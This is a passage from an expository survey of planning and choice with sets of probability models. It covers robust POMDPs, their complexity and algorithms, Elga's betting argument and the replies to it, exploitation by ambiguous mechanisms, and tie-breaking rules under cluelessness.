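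P(worn | alarm) = 0.8q / (0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)).

If the agent knows that q is 0.1, its belief that the machine is worn is 0.47. If it knows only that q lies between 0.05 and 0.2, its belief could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.67. After a second bold step and a second alarm, the range is 0.80 to 0.96.

In general, the new belief b' is proportional to

P(z | s') × Σ_s b(s) T_u(s' | s, a),

where b is the old belief, a is the action, z is the observation and T_u is the set of transition probabilities that nature has picked. The agent sees a and z but never u, so it cannot work out b'.

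The agent could carry the whole range of beliefs forward, but the range leaves out how well each value of q predicted the evidence. The first alarm had a probability of 0.24 if q was 0.2 and 0.135 if q was 0.05. The infra-Bayesian update keeps this information because its measures need not add up to 1. An agent that replanned from the range after every alarm could also abandon its plan, as in the two-step urn.

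### When nature's choice becomes fixed

With full observation and an (s,a)-rectangular set, the best guarantee is the same whether nature must keep its first choice or can change it at every visit. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that the best guarantee can differ between these two cases when the agent doesn't see the state. They call the rule that determines when each of nature's choices becomes permanent "stickiness". It can range from every choice being permanent from the start to no choice ever becoming permanent.

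A delivery drone illustrates the options. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown probability that stays the same throughout the flight. Wind also pushes the drone off course, but its strength changes, so the agent should allow for a different probability at each step. In an intermediate case, a town might try several positions for the monitors that watch its no-fly zones and settle on one only after a drone has entered a zone. The chance of detection can vary until then and is constant afterwards.

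Their main example amounts to the following game. A light turns blue or red with equal probability. If it is red, the agent is in room 2. If it is blue, the agent is in room 1 with probability 0.9 and in room 2 with probability 0.1. The agent sees the light but not the room, and then opens one of two doors. Each room holds a single prize:

| Room | Prize of 200 | Prize of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behind door a, with probability p | Behind door b, with probability 1 − p |
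| 2 | Behind door b, with probability q | Behind door a, with probability 1 − q |

Nature picks p and q, each between 0.1 and 0.9, and it sees the light too.

Suppose first that nature can choose again after the light comes on. After a red light, the agent should open door a two-thirds of the time, which earns 66.67 on average, whatever q is. After a blue light, it should open door a one-third of the time. The agent then earns 63.33 + 10q on average, whatever p is. Nature picks q = 0.1, which gives 64.33. The average over the two lights is 65.5.

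If nature has to use the same q for both lights, the agent can do better by raising the chance of opening door a after a red light from two-thirds to 0.7. It then earns 70 − 10q after a red light. A lower q raises that amount and lowers what the agent earns after a blue light equally, so the average is 66.67 for every q.

The two cases differ because an agent that can't see the state usually needs a policy that depends on past events, and a nature that can change its choice can respond to the same events.

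The gap of 1.17 is small, but the agent can lose more by making the wrong assumption. If it follows the plan for a fixed nature and q can in fact change, q could be 0.1 after a blue light and 0.9 after a red one. The average would then fall to 62.67, which is 4 below the floor the agent had relied on. The plan for a changing nature guarantees 65.5 in both cases, because it also covers the possibility that q stays fixed. Designers who don't know whether q can change can therefore get a valid floor by assuming it can, though the resulting plan is somewhat more cautious.

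Bovy and colleagues also extend the game so that nature's choices can matter more than once. The best guarantee is then 74.03 if nature's choices are permanent from the start, 70.85 if they never are, and 71.90 if each choice becomes permanent as soon as it may have affected what happened.

### Who moves first

The order of play can matter far more. In another of their examples, action a gives a reward of 300 with probability p and action b gives a reward of 300 with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature picks p before it sees the action, the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between a and b and get an expected reward of 150. If nature sees the action first, it sets p to 0.1 against a and 0.9 against b, and the agent's expected reward is 30 whatever it does.

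The agent sees the full state in this example. The order matters because one unknown quantity links the two actions, as at the junction with two doors. The coin toss there protected the agent only because nature couldn't respond to the result. Weather can't react to a random number inside the agent's software, but a human opponent might if they can see the agent's action before choosing their own.

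Papers on robust POMDP algorithms have often left these assumptions implicit. When Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier papers, they found that four assumed a changing nature that sees the agent's action, while two assumed a fixed nature that moves first. In one of the four, Soroush Saghafian had described the problem as one fixed but unknown model, but his solution method let nature change its choice. For a maximin planner, that mismatch would make the calculated guaranteed value lower than necessary. Treating nature as fixed when it can change would be more dangerous, because the calculated value could be too high.

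### The translation into a game

To make the assumptions explicit, Bovy and colleagues translate every robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game, in which two players take turns, chance also plays a part and neither player need see everything. When the agent moves first, each round has three steps:

1. The agent picks an action on the basis of what it has observed.
2. Nature sees the action and picks values for the unknown quantities. It must respect any earlier choice that has become permanent.
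3. Chance determines the next state according to those values, and both players receive their observations.

The game's state includes a record of which choices are permanent. For both players, each policy in the robust POMDP corresponds to exactly one policy in the game, and matching policies earn the same expected reward.

Stickiness also changes the size of the translated game. If nature's choices are never permanent, the game needs only one state for each original state and one for each state-action pair. If nature fixes its choices at the start, the game has to record the exact numbers it chose, and there are infinitely many possible records because p could be any number in an interval.

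Standard theorems about such games don't apply directly, because nature has infinitely many options. Bovy and colleagues prove that a solution nevertheless exists whenever the number of steps is finite. Their proof treats each player as choosing a probability distribution over complete plans. The agent has finitely many plans, nature has infinitely many, and the payoff is linear in each player's distribution. A 1986 theorem about convex games of this kind then gives

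max over π of min over θ of V(π, θ) = min over θ of max over π of V(π, θ),

where π is the agent's policy, θ is nature's policy and V is the expected reward. The agent therefore has an optimal worst-case policy. That policy is also a best response to nature's optimal policy, so nature's policy plays the part of a least favourable prior. For discounted rewards over an infinite future, Bovy and colleagues leave the question open.

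### Logical goals and their complexity

Designers of safety-critical systems often care less about total reward than about whether the system ever enters a forbidden state. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) study goals stated in logic, such as "reach the target", "never hit an obstacle" or "return to the charger again and again". They assume a changing nature and an (s,a)-rectangular set with finitely many corners for each state and action.

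Latha and colleagues prove that solving robust POMDPs and solving partially observable stochastic games are equivalent problems for such goals, because each can be translated into the other in polynomial time. To turn a robust POMDP into a game, they let the second player pick a corner of the set of distributions. By randomising over the corners, that player can produce any distribution in the set. Turning a game into a robust POMDP is harder, because a player in a game may observe something between the agent's move and its own, whereas nature in a robust POMDP gets no such observation. They solve this by adding an intermediate state, in which the agent has only one effective action, that nature can observe before choosing.

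Because of the equivalence, known results about how hard the games are to solve carry over. There are four separate questions. The sure question is whether a plan exists that meets the goal on every possible run, and the almost-sure question is whether one exists that meets it with probability 1. The limit-sure question is whether plans exist that bring the probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The threshold question is whether the agent can guarantee at least a given probability, such as 0.95.

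| Question | Goal | Both see the state | Only nature sees it | Neither sees it fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Avoid or reach | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost sure | Avoid | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost sure | Reach | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | Open in August 2026 |
| Limit-sure | Avoid | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
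| Limit-sure | Reach | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Threshold | Avoid or reach | In NP and coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

"Linear time" means that doubling the size of the model, including its list of corners, roughly doubles the work. That list can be very long. For an EXPTIME-complete problem, every algorithm's running time on the hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the model. If a problem is undecidable, no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs. If a problem is in both NP and coNP, every "yes" or "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

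If a robot can see exactly where it is, a program can quickly determine whether the robot can guarantee that it will avoid an obstacle. If the robot has only a partial view, answering the same question can take exponential time, and no program can determine in every case whether the robot can guarantee a 95% chance of avoiding the obstacle.

Most of this difficulty would remain if the agent had a single prior. An ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP in which every set contains one distribution, and planning over an infinite future is already undecidable in general for ordinary POMDPs. These results also concern the search for a plan in the hardest cases. Checking the guarantee of a given plan that uses limited memory is much easier, and recent algorithms exploit this.

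### Value iteration over beliefs

The earlier algorithms adapt value iteration to beliefs. Takayuki Osogami's 2015 version finds the action with the best worst-case value for each belief, and allows the worst-case probabilities to change at every step. Osogami proved that the value function is convex in the belief, as it is in ordinary POMDPs. Convexity helps an algorithm represent the function compactly. But there are infinitely many beliefs, and their dimension grows with the number of states, so the method suits only small problems.

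Hideaki Nakao, Ruiwei Jiang and Siqian Shen (2021) define the set of models through moments, such as the average of an unknown quantity. After each decision in their model, the agent receives extra information that shows what nature chose. The agent can then compute its belief, which removes the main obstacle. The assumption is reasonable for a driver who learns the actual traffic conditions after each trip, but it would not help the agent whose machine wears out unseen.

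Saghafian's ambiguous POMDPs replace the maximin rule with Hurwicz's rule, which gives weight to the best case as well as the worst. With Alireza Boloori and other co-authors, Saghafian used them to plan medication after organ transplants. Drugs that prevent organ rejection also raise the risk of diabetes. Doctors learn about the patient's condition through imperfect tests, and the available data leave the probabilities of rejection and diabetes uncertain. A pure worst-case rule has difficulty here because a higher dose reduces one risk and increases the other.

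### Training against the worst model

Other methods search directly for a finite-state controller, a small policy with a fixed number of memory nodes. At each step, the current node and the latest observation determine the probabilities of each action and next node. Once designers have chosen a controller, the agent has no choices left to make, and robust dynamic programming can bound its worst-case performance.

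Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, repeat four steps:

1. Take one ordinary POMDP from the set and compute a fast, approximate policy for it.
2. Train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate that policy. Then group the network's internal states into a limited number of memory nodes to get a controller.
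3. Compute the controller's worst-case cost over the whole set.
4. Find a POMDP in the set on which this controller does badly, and start again with that one.

The program runs for up to 50 rounds and keeps the best controller. Training may make the controller worse from one round to the next, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, which comes from examining the finished controller in step 3. The bound is somewhat too cautious because it allows the probabilities to differ between memory nodes, as if the environment depended on what the agent remembered.

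Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four problems. In the first, an aircraft has to avoid an intruder, and two probabilities in the model, including how reliably the pilot responds, lie between 0.6 and 0.8. In the other three, a robot on a grid has to avoid patrols, evade a pursuer or intercept another robot. A move on the grid may cover several cells instead of one, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. Each step adds a penalty of 1, and a crash or similar failure adds 100.

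The baseline below is a controller trained only on the POMDP in the middle of the set. Both methods use the same kind of network and grouping, and the costs are medians over 20 runs. The full-observation column gives the lowest worst-case cost for an agent that sees the state.

| Problem | States | Full observation | Trained on bad cases | Trained on the middle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 13,552 | 94.24 | 102.95 | 105.91 |
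| Avoid | 10,225 | 18.05 | 20.19 | 18.83 |
| Evade | 4,261 | 31.19 | 37.96 | 36.64 |
| Intercept | 4,802 | 16.99 | 79.71 | 110.47 |

Training on bad cases lowered the worst-case cost in two problems and raised it slightly in the other two. The advantage was large only in the interception problem. Grouping the network's states differently lowered the method's cost to 56.20 in that problem and to 18.51 in the patrol problem. Galesloot and colleagues argue that single-model training is unreliable because its results depend heavily on which model the designers pick. In the patrol problem, for example, training on the upper ends of the intervals worked well, but training on the lower ends worked very badly. This is a fair argument for the method, although the single-model runs also had some protection, because the program chose their best controller by its worst-case cost.

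The interception problem also shows how much hidden information can hurt performance. An agent that sees everything can guarantee a cost of 16.99, less than a third of the new method's best median cost. Some of the gap is unavoidable, but some probably comes from step 1. The approximate policy assumes that the agent will see the full state after its next action, which leaves the agent no reason to spend time looking for the other robot.

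An older method based on convex optimisation, which requires designers to choose the memory size in advance, had a worst-case cost of 116.03 on the aircraft problem with three memory nodes and 116.58 with nine. With three nodes, it had the best result of any method on interception, but the new method did better on all four problems when both could use nine. The new method was slower, taking almost three hours per run on the aircraft problem in its most computationally demanding configuration, compared with about 42 minutes for training on the middle model and 19 minutes for the older method with three nodes.

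These problems are far larger than value iteration over beliefs can usually handle, but they are still small. Fourteen independent yes-or-no facts produce 16,384 states, more than the aircraft problem has.

### A hidden model from a long list

In the interval models, every probability can vary separately. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a finite list of complete POMDPs that share the same states, actions and observations. One of them is the true model, and it stays fixed throughout, so the agent may be able to work out which model it faces.

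In one example, an agent crosses a grid to reach an exit while wind sometimes pushes it south. It can't see its position, only whether there is an obstacle in its current row. The obstacle may be in any of three places, each represented by a different model. A policy built for one model hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the others. A robust controller with just two memory nodes moves up at least twice to counter the wind and uses its memory to infer where the obstacle is. Its worst-case penalty is equivalent to at most a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle once.

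The algorithm finds the model on which the current controller performs worst, adjusts the controller slightly to do better on that model, and repeats. An adjustment that helps with one model can hurt with another, so progress is uneven and the algorithm keeps the best controller it has found. It is not guaranteed to find the best possible controller.

The main difficulty is finding the worst model, because the number of models grows quickly with the number of uncertain features. Five features of the environment with ten versions each give 100,000 combinations. The algorithm uses the transitions and rewards that many models share to avoid evaluating each model separately. Galesloot and colleagues report that it handles lists of more than 100,000 models and produces more robust policies than the methods they compared it with.

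Adding every weighted average of the listed worlds would turn the list into a credal set. Each policy's worst case would stay the same, and the agent would still have a reason to learn.

The controllers also outperformed the alternatives on models the algorithm had not used for training. Those models came from the same family, so the result is evidence that the agent can cope with unfamiliar combinations of features its designers had listed, but not that it can cope with features they had left out.

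## Can others exploit an agent that uses a set of models?

Nature is an imagined opponent, but a real opponent can choose which bets to offer an agent, in what order, and how much to tell the agent about them.

### Two bets that pay 5 for certain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a series of offers that seems to cost such an agent money without any deception. The agent thinks that the probability of some event H lies between 0.1 and 0.8. Someone offers it two bets, one straight after the other:

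- **Bet A:** lose 10 if H happens, win 15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B:** win 15 if H happens, lose 10 if it doesn't.

The agent knows from the start that it will be offered both bets and will learn nothing about H between the offers. If it takes both, it gains 5 whether or not H is true. It may have good reason to take only one, for example if it thinks H is very likely. But if it refuses both, it forgoes a certain gain of 5, and Elga argues that no perfectly rational agent would do that.

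If H has probability p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p and bet B is worth 25p − 10. An agent with a single prior accepts A when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. With the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, the lower expectation is −5 for A (at p = 0.8) and −7.5 for B (at p = 0.1). An agent that applies the maximin rule to each bet separately therefore refuses both.

The result changes if the agent plans ahead and counts the bets it already holds. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the lower expectation of each combination:

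| | Take B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| After taking A | 5 | −5 |
| After refusing A | −7.5 | 0 |

Bet B is risky by itself, but it cancels the risk of A. The agent can foresee that it will take B if it has taken A and refuse B otherwise. Its first choice is between a sure gain of 5 and nothing, so it takes A and then B.

Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a maximin agent of this kind takes at least one of the bets, whatever its interval. If the interval ran from 0.1 to 0.3, the agent would take only A, which would be worth at least 7.5. The proof assumes that the agent knows about both offers, remembers its first choice, and expects to keep the same opinion about H and the same decision rule. Bradley and Steele likewise argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of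 decisions, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong.

Elga originally listed a version of maximin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. He withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but added that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. The argument against maximin now serves only as a warning to designers that an agent can still miss the sure 5 if it evaluates every offer separately or doesn't hear about the second offer until it has refused the first.

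### Rules that leave the agent a choice

Elga's argument is stronger against permissive rules such as E-admissibility and maximality. If the agent judges the bets one at a time, these rules let it take or refuse each one, so they let it refuse both.

A strict rule avoids this by giving the agent exact betting odds. Under the midpoint rule, an agent with the interval from 0.1 to 0.8 bets as if the probability of H were 0.45, so it takes both bets. Elga objects that the interval then has no purpose. If the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 0.45, it is also too thin to justify a price of exactly 45 for a ticket that pays 100 if H is true.

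An agent that follows the midpoint rule may also bet in ways that no single prior would allow, a worse defect that Elga acknowledges in the errata and credits to Sarah Moss. Suppose an urn holds red, yellow and black balls in completely unknown proportions. The probability of each colour runs from 0 to 1, so the agent values a ticket that pays 10 on any one colour at 5. It would therefore pay 15 for one ticket on each colour, although the three tickets together pay exactly 10.

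Elga also considers ways to make a permissive agent's choice about B depend on its choice about A. Refusing A might narrow the agent's interval to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it then wants B. But the agent would be changing its opinion about H without any evidence. Alternatively, the agent could keep its opinion and plan to take B whenever it refuses A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once Sally has refused A, B offers her the same gains and losses as it would if nobody had ever mentioned A. Elga concludes that B can't be compulsory in the first case and optional in the second.

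That reply is weaker against a designer than against Sally, because a designer who cares about an agent's total earnings can build it to carry out its plans, even if a choice wouldn't make sense to an agent that had just arrived at that point.

Chandler also shows that looking ahead doesn't by itself stop an agent that follows the permissive rules from refusing both bets. Suppose the agent expects to be equally likely to take or refuse B, whatever it does about A. At p = 0.8, taking A would lower its expected payoff by 5, so the rules let it refuse A. They then let it refuse B too, because B is worth −7.5 at p = 0.1.

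In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) suggests that a permissive agent should guard against its own later choices. If it takes A, it will end up with either both bets or A alone, each of which is the best combination under some distribution in the set. If it refuses A, it may end up with neither bet, which is worse than taking both under every distribution. So it should take A. Sud proves that this rule avoids all such mistakes in any finite series of choices between two bets on the same event.

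Sud then gives an example in which the rule fails. A contestant who knows nothing about H picks one of doors 1 to 3, then one of doors 4 to 6, and receives the total of what is behind them. In each cell, the first number is the total if H happens, and the second is the total if it doesn't.

| | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 or 1 | 5 or 9 | 11 or 7 |
| Door 2 | 9 or 6 | 1 or 14 | 7 or 12 |
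| Door 3 | 12 or 3 | 4 or 11 | 10 or 9 |

If the contestant ignores the first door's payoff, each of the last three doors is best under some distribution, so the contestant may open any of them. Every first door can then lead to a total that is lower than another pair's, whether or not H happens. Doors 1 and 5 pay less than doors 2 and 6, doors 2 and 4 pay less than doors 1 and 6, and doors 3 and 5 pay less than doors 2 and 6. A maximin agent that counts its earlier winnings and doesn't randomise opens doors 3 and 6 and gets at least 9.

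Mahtani doubts that an agent with imprecise probabilities can predict its own later choices. People without a definite probability tend to decide on a whim, like someone who has glimpsed a jar of sweets and has to say whether it holds at least 150. They might easily have decided the other way, so they can't predict what they will do about B, and they can't do the calculation that led the maximin agent to take both bets. Mahtani thinks Elga's own view also has a drawback, because it implies that nearly everyone is irrational in the everyday sense.

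This is a good objection to maximin as a description of people. It matters much less for software that computes the same lower expectations every time. Mahtani also accepts that an agent might settle such cases by an arbitrary but fixed rule.

### Missing a gain and suffering a loss

An agent that refuses Elga's bets misses a sure gain, but nobody takes anything from it. The traditional argument for a single prior concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

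A maximin agent with a fixed set of models can't accept a Dutch book. If it accepts several bets, each with a lower expectation of at least zero, then each bet has an expected value of at least zero under every distribution in the set. Their total does too, so it can't be negative in every outcome.

The drawback of this protection is a gap between the most the agent will pay for a bet and the least it will accept for one. With the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, it will pay at most 1 for a ticket that pays 10 on H, and it won't sell such a ticket for less than 8. At prices between 1 and 8, it neither buys nor sells.

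A permissive agent that treats every choice as open lacks this protection. Someone could offer it the other side of each of Elga's bets, one after the other. The first offer wins 10 if H happens and loses 15 if not, and the second loses 15 if H happens and wins 10 if not. The first has an expected value of 5 at p = 0.8 and the second has an expected value of 7.5 at p = 0.1, so E-admissibility permits the agent to accept both and lose 5 whether or not H happens.

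A maximin agent also loses its protection if it changes its plans without foreseeing the change. For example, the naive agent in the two-step urn paid 0.10 to play a game that gave it the same payoffs as a free ticket it had turned down. Anyone who persuaded it to trade such a ticket plus 0.10 for the game would make a guaranteed profit of 0.10.

### Opponents who create ambiguity

An opponent can also make an agent's situation ambiguous on purpose. *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou, 2011) gives an example in which a designer wants an agent to answer a question truthfully. The agent's payoff depends on its answer and on whether a second player is strong or weak. The agent knows that the second player has a 2/3 chance of being strong.

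| Answer | Payoff if the other is strong | Payoff if the other is weak | Lower expectation before the signal | Lower expectation after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Lie | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Without the designer's signal, the agent lies. But before the agent answers, the designer asks the second player for its type and sends the agent a blue or red signal. Blue means strong and red means weak, or the reverse, and the designer doesn't reveal which code applies. Whichever colour the agent sees, its updated set includes a model in which the other player is certainly strong and a model in which it is certainly weak. The worst case is now 1 for telling the truth and 0 for lying, so the agent tells the truth and earns 1.67 on average instead of 2.

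A seller can gain much more from the same device. Suppose two buyers each place either a high or a low value on a product. A high-value buyer can normally keep some of the benefit of a purchase by claiming to have a low value. After an ambiguous signal, the worst case for a buyer who lies this way is that the other buyer has a high value and gets all the goods. Lying then guarantees no more than honesty does, so the seller can charge each buyer the full value of what it buys. Bose and Renou prove that the seller can take the entire surplus this way, even if the buyers started with no ambiguity.

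An agent that keeps to its original plan avoids this exploitation, because it ignores the signal and lies as it intended. In their *Supplement to "Mechanism Design with Ambiguous Communication Devices"* (2014), Bose and Renou state that ambiguous signals achieve more than ordinary mechanisms only against agents with some form of dynamic inconsistency. Commitment therefore protects the agent, as do update rules that preserve its plan. Enlarging the set to make it rectangular also makes the agent consistent, but doesn't help it here. The larger set makes "weak" more likely in the worst case, so the agent prefers to tell the truth from the start and the designer doesn't need the signal.

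*The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms* (Di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2012) describes a scheme that works even against an agent that keeps to its plans. In a simplified version, a buyer's value for an item is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and only the buyer knows it. The best single price is 50, which earns the seller 25.50 on average. Instead, the seller secretly chooses a number from 1 to 99, then asks the buyer to report a value. The seller charges the reported amount, but refuses to sell if it matches the secret number.

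A buyer who values the item at 60 would like to report 10. But in the worst case 10 is the secret number and the buyer gets nothing, which is no better than paying 60 for the item, so under the maximin rule lying gains the buyer nothing. If the buyer tells the truth for that reason, the seller earns at least 49.51 on average. The buyer makes only one choice and receives no signal, so it has no earlier plan to keep.

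In the full mechanism, the seller adjusts the payments so that every secret rule earns the same revenue, and the buyer therefore has no reason to expect one rule over another. The seller's share grows with the number of possible types and reaches the whole surplus when values can fall anywhere in an interval. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that a seller may therefore want to ask for irrelevant private information to create more types. They think auctions with secret reserve prices may work partly this way. The published version, *The design of ambiguous mechanisms* (2017), adds a class of schemes that are easy to implement and still beat the best unambiguous one.

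A buyer with a single prior would think there was about a 1 in 99 chance that 10 is the secret number, and so would lie. A maximin buyer could escape the simplified scheme by tossing a coin to decide whether to report 1 or 2. At most one of these is the secret number, so a buyer with a value of 60 would gain at least 29 on average. Bose and Renou note that Di Tillio and colleagues consider only buyers who don't randomise.

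Randomising doesn't always protect the agent. It doesn't help in the example with the blue and red signals, where any chance of lying lowers the worst case. In a variant with different payoffs, it does defeat the signal, but Bose and Renou found a more elaborate procedure that removes the benefit of randomising. They leave open whether a designer can always find such a procedure.

A sender who decides what evidence a receiver will see can also use ambiguous messages to persuade. *Ambiguous Cheap Talk* (2022) cites work by Beauchêne and colleagues on how such a sender can do better with ambiguous messages when the receiver is averse to ambiguity. For example, the witness's report about the hidden coin made the agent willing to give up a bet worth 5 for a payment of 4, so anyone who wanted to buy the bet cheaply would have had a reason to arrange the report.

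Aversion to ambiguity doesn't always help one side at the other's expense. Bose and Mutuswami (2012) show that even slight ambiguity about the distribution of a seller's valuation makes possible an almost efficient mechanism for trade between the seller and a buyer. Both sides are willing to join it, and it needs no outside subsidy.

### Opponents who know more

The same reluctance to bet can protect an agent from someone with better information. Suppose the probability of H is either 0.3 or 0.7, and an opponent knows which. The opponent sells tickets for 4.80 each. When the probability is 0.3, the tickets pay 10 if H happens, and when it is 0.7, they pay 10 if H doesn't happen.

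An agent that gives H a probability of 0.5, and ignores the information in the offer, values either ticket at 5 and buys. But every ticket is worth only 3, so the agent loses 1.80 per purchase on average. A maximin agent with the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 pays no more than 3 for either ticket, so the opponent can't profit from it.

The Bayesian agent wrongly assumes that the opponent's choice of ticket has nothing to do with H, much as Bob assumed that his answers had nothing to do with Omega's question. An agent whose prior allowed for informed sellers would treat the offer as evidence that the ticket was overpriced, and decline. The maximin agent gets the same protection without having to model the seller, but only if its interval is wide enough. If the true probability of H were 0.1, the opponent could charge it 3 for tickets worth 1. The maximin agent would also turn down the ticket at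 4.80 from a seller who knew nothing about H, even when the ticket was worth 7.

### Survival in markets

Over many trades, small disadvantages could leave a cautious agent with almost no share of the market. Suppose two traders bet repeatedly on flips of a fair coin, and each divides its wealth between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. One is certain that the chance of heads is 0.7, and the other knows that it is 0.5. If they start with equal wealth, the second is about 6,000 times richer than the first after 100 flips with 50 heads.

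A maximin trader whose probabilities for heads range from 0.3 to 0.7 keeps its wealth as long as a ticket that pays 10 on heads costs between 3 and 7. At those prices, it buys equal numbers of tickets on heads and tails, so it gets the same payoff either way.

That result depends on a market whose total wealth is the same whichever way the coin lands. In 2008, the economist Scott Condie found that maximin investors can survive alongside investors with correct probabilities in such a market, but generally not when the market as a whole is risky. Someone then has to hold the risk, and whoever does earns a higher return on average. An investor that insists on the same payoff in every state gives up that extra return each period, and its share of total wealth shrinks towards zero.

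Ani Guerdjikova and Emanuela Sciubba later studied traders who use the smooth ambiguity rule instead of maximin. These traders can survive in a risky market, and even influence its prices in the long run, if their aversion to ambiguity falls enough as they become better off. They save more as a precaution, and the extra saving can make up for what their caution costs them.

Competing against traders who know the true probabilities is a severe test, and a Bayesian trader with a fixed wrong model and the same savings habits would also fail it. Market share is also a poor measure of success for an agent built to avoid disaster, because the agent may do what its designers wanted while other traders grow richer.

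## Does caution leave the agent unable to act?

A cautious trader loses market share because it turns down risks that others accept. Outside markets, an agent that plans with a set of models can also do too little. Its decision rule may permit so many options that it gives no guidance, it may always fall back on a default, or its set of models may be so wide that no evidence can change its choices.

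### Rules that permit almost everything

Under maximality and E-admissibility, an agent may take either of two options if each is better under some distribution in its set. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that this leaves the agent paralysed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that sets are used partly to represent options the agent can't rank. That is a good defence of sets as a record of belief, but a machine still has to act, and its designers will want to know how often these rules allow more than one option.

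Caution may very often leave an agent unable to act if it cares about the distant future. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares two charities. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, saved a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The nets look far better, but saving lives may raise or lower the future population, and a larger population may speed up innovation or strain the environment.

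Such effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a donation that saves one child does no good on balance if it raises the risk by one part in ten quadrillion.

Nobody has evidence that precise, so Mogensen argues that a reasonable credal set includes some distribution under which granting the wish does more good. Maximality then permits either donation, even for a donor who wants only to do the most good. Mogensen concedes that there is no proof that a rational agent's probabilities must be so spread out, and that the argument rests largely on intuition.

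Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) assign numbers to the choice in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. In a slightly altered version of their example, the nets are worth 10 to one child and the wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 0.3 if the agent pays for the wish, and between 0.2 and 0.8 if it pays for the nets. The expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 30 for the nets.

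Maximality and E-admissibility permit either donation. The direct benefit of the nets would have to rise from 10 to more than 76 before either rule required the agent to choose them. Even if the nets saved seven children instead of one, the agent could still choose either donation.

### Ways to break the tie

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that under maximality a single outlying distribution can stop an action from being required. If an action's expected value ranges from just below 0 to 1,000,000 across the set of distributions, and doing nothing is worth 0, maximality permits doing nothing. If slight new evidence then raises the bottom of the range to just above 0, maximality requires the action, although the case for it has hardly changed.

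Vinding would let one option be better than another to a degree. If neither has the higher expected value under every distribution, the degree to which A beats B is

(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (half the width of A's range + half the width of B's range).

For ranges of −1 to 100 and −100 to 1, the formula gives 0.98. Vinding presents it as a simple illustration and thinks better formulas may exist.

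Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which ignores the people for whom the agent can't tell which option is better. In the charity example, the agent can't tell which donation is better for future generations, so it ignores them and compares 10 for the nets with 1 for the wish.

| Rule | Value of the nets | Value of the wish | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | −60 to 30 | 6 | Either |
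| Maximin | −60 | 6 | The wish |
| Midpoints | −15 | 6 | The wish |
| Bracketing | 10 | 1 | The nets |

So the tie-breaking rules give different answers in the case where the agent needs them. The midpoint rule also depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the highest chance of running out of resources were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the midpoint for the nets would be 7.5 and the agent would choose them.

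A judge of an essay competition that Vinding entered pointed out that the midpoint rule violates independence. Vinding gives an example with four distributions, under which A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, and B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A has the higher midpoint. Suppose we add a background event that neither option influences, worth −1, −1, 1 and 1. A's total then ranges from −2 to 0 and B's from −1 to 1, so the rule now favors B. Vinding replies that this can happen only where maximality gives no ranking. This is correct, but for an altruist the background includes nearly everything in the universe, and its value is extremely uncertain.

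Vinding expects unclear cases to be much rarer under a graded rule. Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that grading helps, arguing that people understand long-run consequences too coarsely to say which end of the range lies further from zero. If an action has a direct benefit of 10 and long-run effects anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000, it beats doing nothing only to degree 0.01, and lowering the bottom of the range by more than 20 reverses the verdict.

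Bracketing can produce cycles. Suppose three options have these expected values for three people, and each range can vary independently of the others:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Option C | 0 to 3 | 1 | 2 |

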